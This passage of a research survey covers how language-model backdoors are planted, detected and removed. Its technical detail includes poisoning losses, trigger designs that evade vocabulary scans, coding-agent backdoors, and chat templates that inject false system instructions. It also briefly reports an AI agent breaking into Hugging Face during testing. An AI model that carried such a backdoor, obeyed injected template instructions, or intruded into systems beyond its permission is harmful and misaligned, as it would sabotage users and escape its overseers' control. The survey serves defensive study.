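- RIPPLe with embedding surgery still reached 63.1% on sentiment with the exact data and 50.0–55.8% with proxy data.
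- RIPPLe alone reached 50.5% with the exact data and 10.3–29.6% with proxy data.
- Embedding surgery alone reached 38.6% with the exact data.

Using the victim's settings when planting the backdoor didn't help the attacker. Kurita and colleagues suggest defending against the backdoor by training at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. However, the new settings lowered an unpoisoned model's score by two points, to 90.9%. The defence is also only partial, because the toxicity ASR for RIPPLe with embedding surgery stayed between 81.7% and 100%.

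Cui and colleagues found that longer texts also weaken these backdoors, as does fine-tuning on more clean data, which sharply reduced one attack's ASR in the test described earlier. A company with a lot of its own data is therefore better protected than one that fine-tunes briefly on a few thousand sentences.

Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and reached an ASR of 100% with clean accuracy of 92%. The film distributor could likewise use a film's title as a trigger. Ideally the film would be unreleased, because no honest reviews of it would exist yet to weaken the backdoor.

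### Poisoning the lower layers

A higher learning rate weakens a backdoor partly because of where the backdoor is stored. Fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, point out that earlier attacks computed their loss from the top layer's output, so the backdoor ended up mainly in the upper layers.

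Their method applies the same classification layer C to the output of every layer and adds up the losses. If hᵢ is layer i's vector for a clean text with label y, and ĥᵢ is its vector for a triggered text, the attacker minimises

L = Σᵢ [L_P(C(ĥᵢ), y*) + L_FT(C(hᵢ), y)].

Even the lowest layers then have to respond to the trigger, and the victim's training leaves those layers mostly as they were.

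Li and colleagues tested this with a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate in Kurita and colleagues' main experiments. The table shows the attack success rate on film reviews after fine-tuning.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned model | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
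| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

Layerwise poisoning clearly lasts longer than RIPPLe, though the comparison leaves out embedding surgery, which had made RIPPLe much more durable. Layerwise poisoning is still far from reliable, and accuracy was two to five points below that of the unpoisoned model. In the last row, the attack nearly fails. IMDB reviews average 230 words and SST-2 sentences about ten, so an attacker who prepares a backdoor on short texts can expect little success against a victim who works with long ones.

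The same paper introduces triggers made of two tokens that work only together. During poisoning, Li and colleagues train the model to ignore either token alone, so a defender who tests the vocabulary one token at a time does not find the trigger. On one set of spam emails, the paired trigger had an attack success rate of 72.4%, compared with 48.4% for a single token.

### Backdoors for an unknown task

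All these attackers know that the victim will classify film reviews or filter spam. Someone who publishes a general-purpose BERT often doesn't know the victim's task, so they can't choose a target label. They can instead make the trigger control the vector that BERT passes to whatever classifier the victim builds.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) does this with a vector v that the attacker chooses in advance. Starting from an honest model E, the attacker trains a copy E′ to make the following sum small:

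Σ ‖E′(t(x)) − v‖² + Σ ‖E′(x) − E(x)‖².

The first part pulls the vector for every triggered text towards v, whatever the text is about. The second part keeps the vectors for ordinary texts as they were in the clean model. The victim then adds an output layer and fine-tunes. If the backdoor survives, that layer still receives nearly the same vector for every triggered text and gives them all the same label.

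The attacker can't choose the label, because the victim's training decides which one v falls under. A spammer's trigger may make the classifier mark every email containing it as spam. The attacker can plant several triggers with different vectors and, with query access, try each one on the finished classifier. *UOR* (2023) learns the vectors during the poisoning instead of having the attacker pick them, and spreads them apart so that different triggers are more likely to reach different labels.

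The *BadPre* attack described earlier is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that teaching the model random words worked better than teaching it antonyms. Across ten kinds of task, they report that the trigger reduced performance by up to 100%, while the models worked normally on clean text. They also note that longer poisoning made the attack stronger but tended to lower accuracy on clean text.

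An untargeted backdoor can serve for sabotage but is nearly useless for persuasion. If the film distributor's trigger made the model label bad reviews as good, it would also make the model label good reviews as bad.

A backdoor made for a known task can also change the model's output when the victim fine-tunes it for a different one. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models for unrelated classification tasks and found that texts containing the trigger received a noticeably different mix of labels from clean texts. For example, a backdoor planted to influence the classification of film reviews might push news articles that contain the trigger into one category. This doesn't help the attacker, and the victim might notice it.

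Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so it does not remove TFLexAttack, the training-free tokenizer attack described earlier. But the tokenizer is a readable file, and a victim who compares it with the original can see what the attacker changed.

### Chat models and coding agents

Assistants go through much more training than a BERT classifier, and some of it is meant to remove bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors survive this training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. The backdoor persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial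 training taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

Later evidence is mixed on whether safety training can remove backdoors, though many people had concluded that it can't. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several backdoors that disable a model's refusals but that a developer can remove by repeating the safety training. One study it cites found that when the trigger is short, the harmful request still dominates the model's internal activity, so training the model to refuse such requests changes the same pathways that the backdoor uses. Backdoors with longer triggers last better, but according to the survey, those triggers are unlikely to look natural in real use. Among agents, the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' base models still worked after clean fine-tuning,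 as did some backdoors planted through pre-training data.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attack on coding agents. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, controls all of its training data, and publishes the result. The attacker can't choose who downloads the model or which harness it runs in, but can run popular harnesses to learn how they format their text. The trigger reaches the agent in the output of a tool, for instance when the agent opens a file in a code repository. The agent then takes an action that harms the user, such as deleting the user's files.

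The researchers backdoored Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two models small enough to run on ordinary computers. On code repositories unlike those in the training data, the ASR was between 84.1% and 94.8%, depending on the model and the harmful action. With half as much poisoned data, it was between 32.7% and 63.4%. False activations were zero in every case but one, where they averaged 5%. The next table shows how well one of the backdoors worked in three harnesses, though the researchers had used only Claude Code to prepare the poisoned data.

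| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Another version of the backdoor works only in a chosen harness. Its attack success rate there was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one, and it was zero in other harnesses. A hub that tested the model in a different harness would miss the backdoor.

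Syros and colleagues then gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks. The ASR hardly changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. They conclude that training on good behaviour doesn't protect against backdoors. Their evidence is thin, because the attacker ran this training to repair the model's coding ability, and it lasted at most 22 steps on 100 to 200 tasks. A victim who fine-tuned the model on thousands of tasks might get a different result.

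Microsoft, where several of these researchers work, published a related account for security staff two days after its warning about edited weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

A victim who downloads a model usually gets only the weights from the attacker. Kurita and colleagues proposed testing a finished classifier by inserting each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and recording how often the prediction flips. In the sentiment and toxicity models, triggers stood out as rare words that flipped predictions unusually often, but they were less clear in the spam model. Paired triggers defeat this test, and it does not directly apply to text generators, which have no fixed set of labels to flip.

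*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in generative models without prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the right prompts can make them reproduce parts of those examples. The scanner picks out the trigger from this leaked text with the help of the unusual patterns the trigger produces in the model's attention and output probabilities. Microsoft presented the research as groundwork for scanning open models at scale.

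*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In six models with backdoors that write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers and may miss one that depends on context.

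Another method identified the subject of a backdoor's trigger but not its exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method on a public reconstruction of one of the Sleeper Agents models. The phrases that the method ranked highest were close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

These methods run the suspect model or study how it behaves. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect. The defender needs the base model from which the suspect was made, and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. The method works in four steps:

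1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the change made by fine-tuning, ΔW = W − W_base.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, compute a score s for how strongly ΔW in the early layers acts on that token.
3. Compute the same scores for the clean fine-tunes, and convert s to z = (s − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's clean scores.
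4. Report the token with the highest z, after discarding punctuation and fragments of words.

The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to act strongly on the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. With the conversion, the top token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with well under a billion parameters. When attackers kept the early layers unchanged, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

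Khilar also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to keep the trigger's score low. The method then failed every time, while the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt and clean accuracy stayed the same. Model size is another limit. Khilar cites research on adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. A related detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5.

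An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons to plant a command-running backdoor in language models. In an 8-billion-parameter agent model, editing seven neurons gave an attack success rate of at least 98.8% and no false activations in the tests. An AI agent then built a detector that looks for signs of such edits without a clean copy of the model for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test set and 9.7% of the clean ones.

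At those rates, false alarms would overwhelm anyone who scanned a whole model hub. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models on a hub have this kind of backdoor. The detector would flag about 91 of them, along with roughly 9,700 clean models, so fewer than one flagged model in a hundred would be backdoored. The detector is more useful to a company that is checking a single model and can investigate an alarm.

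Comparison with a trusted original works better. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". The comparison helps because these edits change a few vectors a lot, while benign fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. It requires the uploader to name the true base model, and it can't be made for a model that the attacker trained from scratch. It may also miss a backdoor planted through ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights broadly too.

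Khilar reviews cryptographers' proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can construct weights with a backdoor that no efficient test will find, so no efficient test can catch every backdoor. Those proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. For backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, however, Kaneko argues that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can teach.

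### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender who finds part of the backdoor can't necessarily disable it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch languages when the input contains a trigger. It separated the models' internal activity into features, some of which identified the trigger almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the language switch, but switching off certain other features did suppress it.

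*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies how a defender who has only the published agent might remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, its harmful action or how the attacker trained the agent. The defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears. The hope is that unlearning the known backdoor will also remove the unknown one.

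The experiments used Qwen3-8B on agent tasks in banking, office work and daily life. The triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the harmful actions included transferring money and deleting files. Before the defence, the backdoors worked about 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never activated without it.

Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. The original survived fully in 15 experiments and partly in 10. In another 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. These 44 cases would make up the remaining 44% if there were 100 experiments, but the paper reports 115, so its percentages probably leave some out. The original never survived fully when both triggers were of the same type, for example two languages. A defender can't deliberately match the attacker's trigger type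 without knowing what it is.

The unlearning step achieved most of the remaining backdoor removal, and its success depended on what the model learned to do instead. The original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four backdoors, a defender who planted another erased only about 36% of the original ones. Unlearning the added backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender had one of the attacker's real triggers, and unlearning it removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

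These results are better than Sleeper Agents would suggest, but the experiments favour the defender. Huang and colleagues trained their models to announce that they had detected the trigger before acting, so that they could measure recognition and action separately. A real attacker would have no reason to include this announcement. Its wording was the same for all triggers of one type, which may be why one backdoor so easily replaced another of its type. The backdoors also weren't designed to survive further training, and all the experiments used a single model.

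After successful removal, the model's middle layers still showed signs of recognising the trigger. The paper doesn't test whether later training could reconnect that recognition to a harmful action. Huang and colleagues could measure what was left because they knew the original trigger. A company that applied the method to a downloaded agent would have no direct way to check whether its model was one of the few in which the backdoor survived.

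## How often do attackers have this access in practice?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose what the attacker could access. Kathrin Grosse and three colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry what outsiders can access in practice. According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, very few of their companies open the training data to outsiders, which supports the objection that attackers lack access. But about half fine-tune models that somebody else trained, and this weakens the objection.

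### A survey of 271 practitioners

The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn, Twitter and professional Slack groups, and excluded those who worked only with finished tools such as ChatGPT. About half of the respondents had models in production. The table shows the answers most relevant to backdoors, as shares of all 271 respondents.

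| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can't access the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data and also submit inputs to the model | 4.7% |
| Outsiders can submit inputs to the model | 39.5% |
| The company fine-tunes third-party models | 48.1% |
| The company uses no third-party models | 24.3% |

An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning data has to change the training set and later deliver the trigger. In the survey, only 4.7% of respondents, or about 13 people, described a system where outsiders could access both the training data and the model's inputs. Even this figure may be too high, because the survey asked about access in general, and someone who can read a dataset can't necessarily change it.

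This figure may also be too low, because a training set closed to outsiders can still contain public text. Among respondents with closed training sets, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker without access to these companies' storage may still be able to publish text that ends up in it.

Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with 32 backdoor papers from an earlier literature review, which dealt mainly with images. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 20 of the papers and less than 10% in the other 12. Among the respondents, 30.3% used no public data, 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from public sources, and at most 10.7% took 10–30%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume that attackers control too much data.

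The comparison is rough. The printed questionnaire has no answer between 15% and 25%, so few companies were likely to appear in the middle range. The public share is also an upper limit on what one attacker could alter, since no single stranger can write all the web text used by a company that takes 60% of its text from the web. This limit strengthens the criticism of the 20 papers, but the criticism applies less to recent work on language models. Souly and colleagues, for instance, backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo by poisoning less than 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000 examples.

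An attacker who publishes a model doesn't need access to the victim's training data. About 48% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, while only 12 of the 32 papers studied that situation. The survey results don't show how many of these companies also accept inputs from outsiders. If the two answers were unrelated, about 19% of respondents would do both (0.481 × 0.395 ≈ 0.19), which is four times the figure for data poisoning. Each of those companies would still have to choose the attacker's model. 88.8% of respondents also used open-source code to develop their models, which is how a malicious training library would reach them.

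Respondents described their own systems and could report only the access they knew about. A quarter skipped at least one of the four main questions about access but are still counted in the totals behind the percentages. Among the 203 who answered all four, 13 people would be 6.4%. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 7% through chance alone, even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features, or measured values, which suggests their data was more often tables and small images than text.

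The survey's age matters most for third-party models. Companies' production systems increasingly use open-weight language models, which anyone can download, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*. Few organisations can afford to pre-train a language model, so among companies that work with text, the share that depends on somebody else's weights is probably well above 48.1%.

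### How people choose a model

A backdoor in published weights does no harm until someone installs the model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Users can't judge a model by reading its weights, so they have to rely on signs such as the publisher's name, download count or benchmark scores. An attacker can fake or borrow most of these.

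The simplest trick is to upload a model under a lookalike name. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited an open model to state a falsehood as fact, then uploaded it under an account name that differed from the real publisher's by one letter. It "looked just like the real one", according to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. The trick works on people who copy or type the wrong name, so the attacker has little control over who the victims are.

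Reused account names can also expose careful users who chose a good model years ago and have no reason to check it again. If a publisher deletes an account and the hub lets a stranger register the old name, any program that still fetches a model under that name will download the stranger's files.

An attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter and benefit from users' trust in the base model. A user may download the base model from its real publisher and check that the file is genuine, then add a backdoored adapter from someone unknown. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *Tech extra the model you downloaded*, warns that a company that screens models only by country of origin can still install a backdoored adapter from a domestic supplier.

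Benchmark scores offer little protection against backdoored models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that developers can easily fine-tune a model to pass a benchmark. An attacker may not need to tune a model to the benchmark, because a backdoored model that is good at coding will attract users who choose by results. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoored agents on clean tasks to restore their coding ability.

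Some users want a model that no well-known publisher offers, such as an "abliterated" model, whose uploader has removed its tendency to refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights differ from the original model's by design, so a user can't detect a backdoor just by checking whether the weights have changed.

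### What attackers have put on model hubs

A malicious model on a hub may contain harmful software, altered instructions or a learned backdoor. These require different skills from the attacker and different checks from the user, but news reports don't always distinguish them.

Düzgün scanned all of Hugging Face's public model repositories and found five malicious models from two uploaders. The models had 2,428 downloads in total, though some people may have downloaded more than one model or never run what they downloaded. The attackers had hidden malware in the files or altered the chat templates. Düzgün reports no learned backdoors. All five models used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers.

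*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an uploader called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows program that would give the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The program did nothing by itself because it came after the end of the model data, in a part of the file that model-loading software doesn't read. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat template in both files, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The new version added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it.

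The other three models came from an uploader called timdedid. Their chat template checks each message for a trigger phrase and, when it finds the phrase, inserts a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. A user would see the same behavior as with a learned backdoor, but the models' weights contain no backdoor. Anyone can read the instruction in the template, and replacing the template removes it.

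Hugging Face disabled the five models, Faisal reports, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models.

Researchers had described this kind of attack before Düzgün found it in use. In July, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reported that attackers could hide instructions in chat templates. Fogel and others then tested the idea on 18 models from seven families, according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*. The attacker takes a legitimate model, edits its template and republishes it, without training anything or getting into the victim's systems. Attackers were using the technique about 16 months after Fogel's report, so they do adopt published methods that take little enough effort.

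Some model file formats store the model's computational graph, a list of the operations that turn inputs into outputs. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) shows that an attacker can also tamper with a model file by editing this graph to get around the model's safeguards. As with the templates, the attacker doesn't have to train the model.

Hubs themselves can also be vulnerable. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then revealed that an unreleased model it had been testing on a hacking benchmark was responsible, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. The security company HiddenLayer reports that the agent left files in public repositories. Adding files is different from altering another publisher's weights, but an intruder who could replace a popular model's weights would reach all its future users without having to persuade them to trust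 a new name.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a learned backdoor in a language model against a real victim. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, and siliconsandstudio reached a similar conclusion about named Chinese models. Neither statement covers private systems, and Semgrep's also excludes obscure models. Poisoning in a broader sense has happened, for example in early attacks on Gmail's spam filter. Grosse and colleagues mention other cases from an earlier survey of companies.

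### What it costs to plant a backdoor

High cost doesn't explain the lack of confirmed cases. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open model in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Her backdoor needed only ten malicious training examples and let an attacker run code remotely (ThreatCluster, *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, 2026).

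Most of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier required far more than ten examples. But someone who trains the model can also choose the learning rate, the amount of clean data and how often the model sees each example, while a contractor who slips ten examples into a company's dataset controls none of these. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attackers who publish models than about those who contribute data.

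Other demonstrations were similarly cheap:

- The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on backdooring a model with 7 billion parameters. In a coding agent, the model worked normally until it saw a trigger phrase, and then it stole credentials, according to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*.
- Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, used an ordinary office request as the trigger, so that employees would activate the backdoor themselves.
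- sshh12 (2025), in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, had already spent a weekend training a model that put vulnerabilities into some of the code it wrote.

In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, another backdoor for open-weight models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026).

Attackers also need less skill than they used to. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told AI agents in plain language what a backdoor should do. The agents then worked out which weights to change. Each backdoor cost less than $30 and needed no training. The researchers attacked five models that process images and text, with up to 4 billion parameters, and the highest success rate was 100%.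 Zeng and colleagues credit an AI agent with discovering the main idea behind their neuron-editing method.

These prices cover only producing a backdoored model. The attacker still has to get someone to install it and then has to deliver the trigger. The five models that Düzgün found averaged nearly 500 downloads, which suggests that unknown uploaders can attract users but can't choose who they are.

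### Few attempts, or poor detection?

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attackers rarely try to use learned backdoors, or that nobody notices when they do.

Many backdoors would probably go undetected. Düzgün's scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates, and the accompanying tool cleans a file without changing its weights, so a learned backdoor would survive. Scanners for learned backdoors are new and unreliable on some kinds of trigger. Victims may not notice either, because a spam message that a backdoored filter lets through looks like any other mistake.

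*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, replies that anyone can examine an open model, while outsiders can't audit a closed one. This is a fair point, but being able to examine open models doesn't mean that anyone has examined most of the 3.27 million models on Hugging Face.

Evidence also suggests that attackers rarely need learned backdoors. Mir2k had the model ask users to run a command, and timdedid edited a short piece of text. Someone who can succeed this way has little reason to train a backdoor, even for $50. A backdoor that runs commands also leaves traces outside the model. If a coding agent downloads a script from an unfamiliar server, security software may record the connection, and an investigator can replay the conversation to see what the model does.

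A simple calculation shows how much the lack of cases can tell us. Suppose each attack has the same independent probability d of becoming publicly known. The chance that n attacks all stay hidden is

P(no known case) = (1 − d)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 36% for 20 attacks and 0.6% for 100. If each has a 1% chance of being discovered, 100 attacks would still all stay hidden about 37% of the time. A few dozen attacks could therefore easily have gone unnoticed, but thousands are unlikely to have done so unless discovery is extremely rare.

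We don't know d, and it depends on what the backdoor does. It should be much higher for a backdoor that deletes files than for one that makes reviews of a certain film look slightly better. The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence that destructive backdoors are rare, but weak evidence about subtle bias, because people might never notice a reason to investigate it.

### When is prompt injection cheaper?

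Attackers can instead use prompt injection, which needs neither training data nor a published model. The victim's model only has to read the attacker's text. In the survey, 39.5% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs, and 4.7% also opened their training data to them. The gap is only a rough guide, because prompt injection works on models that follow instructions and many of the respondents' models didn't. The survey also didn't ask about web pages and documents that an agent opens by itself, which outsiders can write without any access to the system.

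The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes such an attack, which worked on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with standard settings. The attacker spreads instructions through the source code of a software library. When a user asks the agent to check that library for security problems, the agent runs the attacker's code. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with the command-running backdoor they planted through pre-training, but they needed 100 million poisoned tokens.

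The table compares four ways to make someone else's agent do harm.

| Method | What the victim has to do | What a defender can find | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Let the agent read the attacker's text | The instructions, in the text | Removing the text or blocking its source |
| Malware in a model file | Download the file and start the program | The program | Deleting the file, and cleaning the computer if the program ran |
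| Altered chat template | Use the model with its template | The instructions, in the template | Replacing the template |
| Learned backdoor | Use the model on an input with the trigger | Sometimes signs in the weights or the model's behaviour | Replacing the model, or retraining it successfully |

An attacker would still have reasons to choose a learned backdoor. With injected instructions, the attacker has to state what they want, so a filter or a human reader can find the instructions, and a developer can train later models to ignore them. A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary word or date that doesn't look suspicious. One published model with a backdoor can also affect many organisations over a long period, including some that never let their agents read outside text. This might suit a government that wants access to many systems later more than a criminal who wants money quickly.

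A backdoor also works when the attacker can't change the input. The film distributor, for example, relies on customers to mention a film's title. But it would probably be cheaper for the distributor to post a few hundred favourable reviews under false names.

A dishonest employee of a company that trains models avoids most of the costs that keep outsiders away from learned backdoors, adoption above all.

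### Signatures and provenance records

Users can protect themselves against some of these attacks without being able to recognise a backdoor. The simplest way is to pin a model's exact version and hash, as developers do with software packages. A hostile fine-tune has a different hash, so it doesn't affect people who have pinned the original release, as flyingpenguin points out. Pinning also protects against a reused account name. In the Mir2k case, a user who had pinned the 24 November version would have kept the earlier, harmless template, although the file already contained the hidden program.

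A digital signature adds information about who made the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes over the publisher's hub account but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a replacement file. But a malicious publisher can sign its own files, so Mir2k could have put valid signatures on both malicious models.

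What an attacker can do also depends on the file format. Düzgün explains that software for loading safetensors, another common format, rejects files with extra data after the weights, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did. The format doesn't protect against harmful chat templates, which are in a separate file, or learned backdoors, which are in the weights.

A provenance record goes further and lists what went into a model, including the base model, the training data, the code and the people responsible for each step. A company can use it to check whether its model descends from one later found to be compromised, and to identify the original that a fine-tuned model should be compared with. The record is useful only if someone other than the publisher can confirm it, so Semgrep calls for independent auditors like those who test ordinary software.

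In its 2024 guidance on secure software development for generative AI, NIST advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning before training, record where the data came from, and verify the integrity and provenance of any outside model before using it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain systems to address poisoning "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification important because outsiders' access varies so much between systems. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating weights like code by auditing them before deployment and monitoring them for later changes.

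Provenance can't show whether the original publisher is honest. Semgrep cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. Thompson's compiler inserted a backdoor into the programs it produced, including new versions of itself, so reading the source code didn't reveal the backdoor. Flyingpenguin replies that programmers can address this by rebuilding the software independently and comparing the results. For a model, that would mean training it again from the documented data, which is possible only if the developer publishes the data. Retraining could expose tampering with the finished weights, but not poison already in the data, because the new model would learn the same backdoor.
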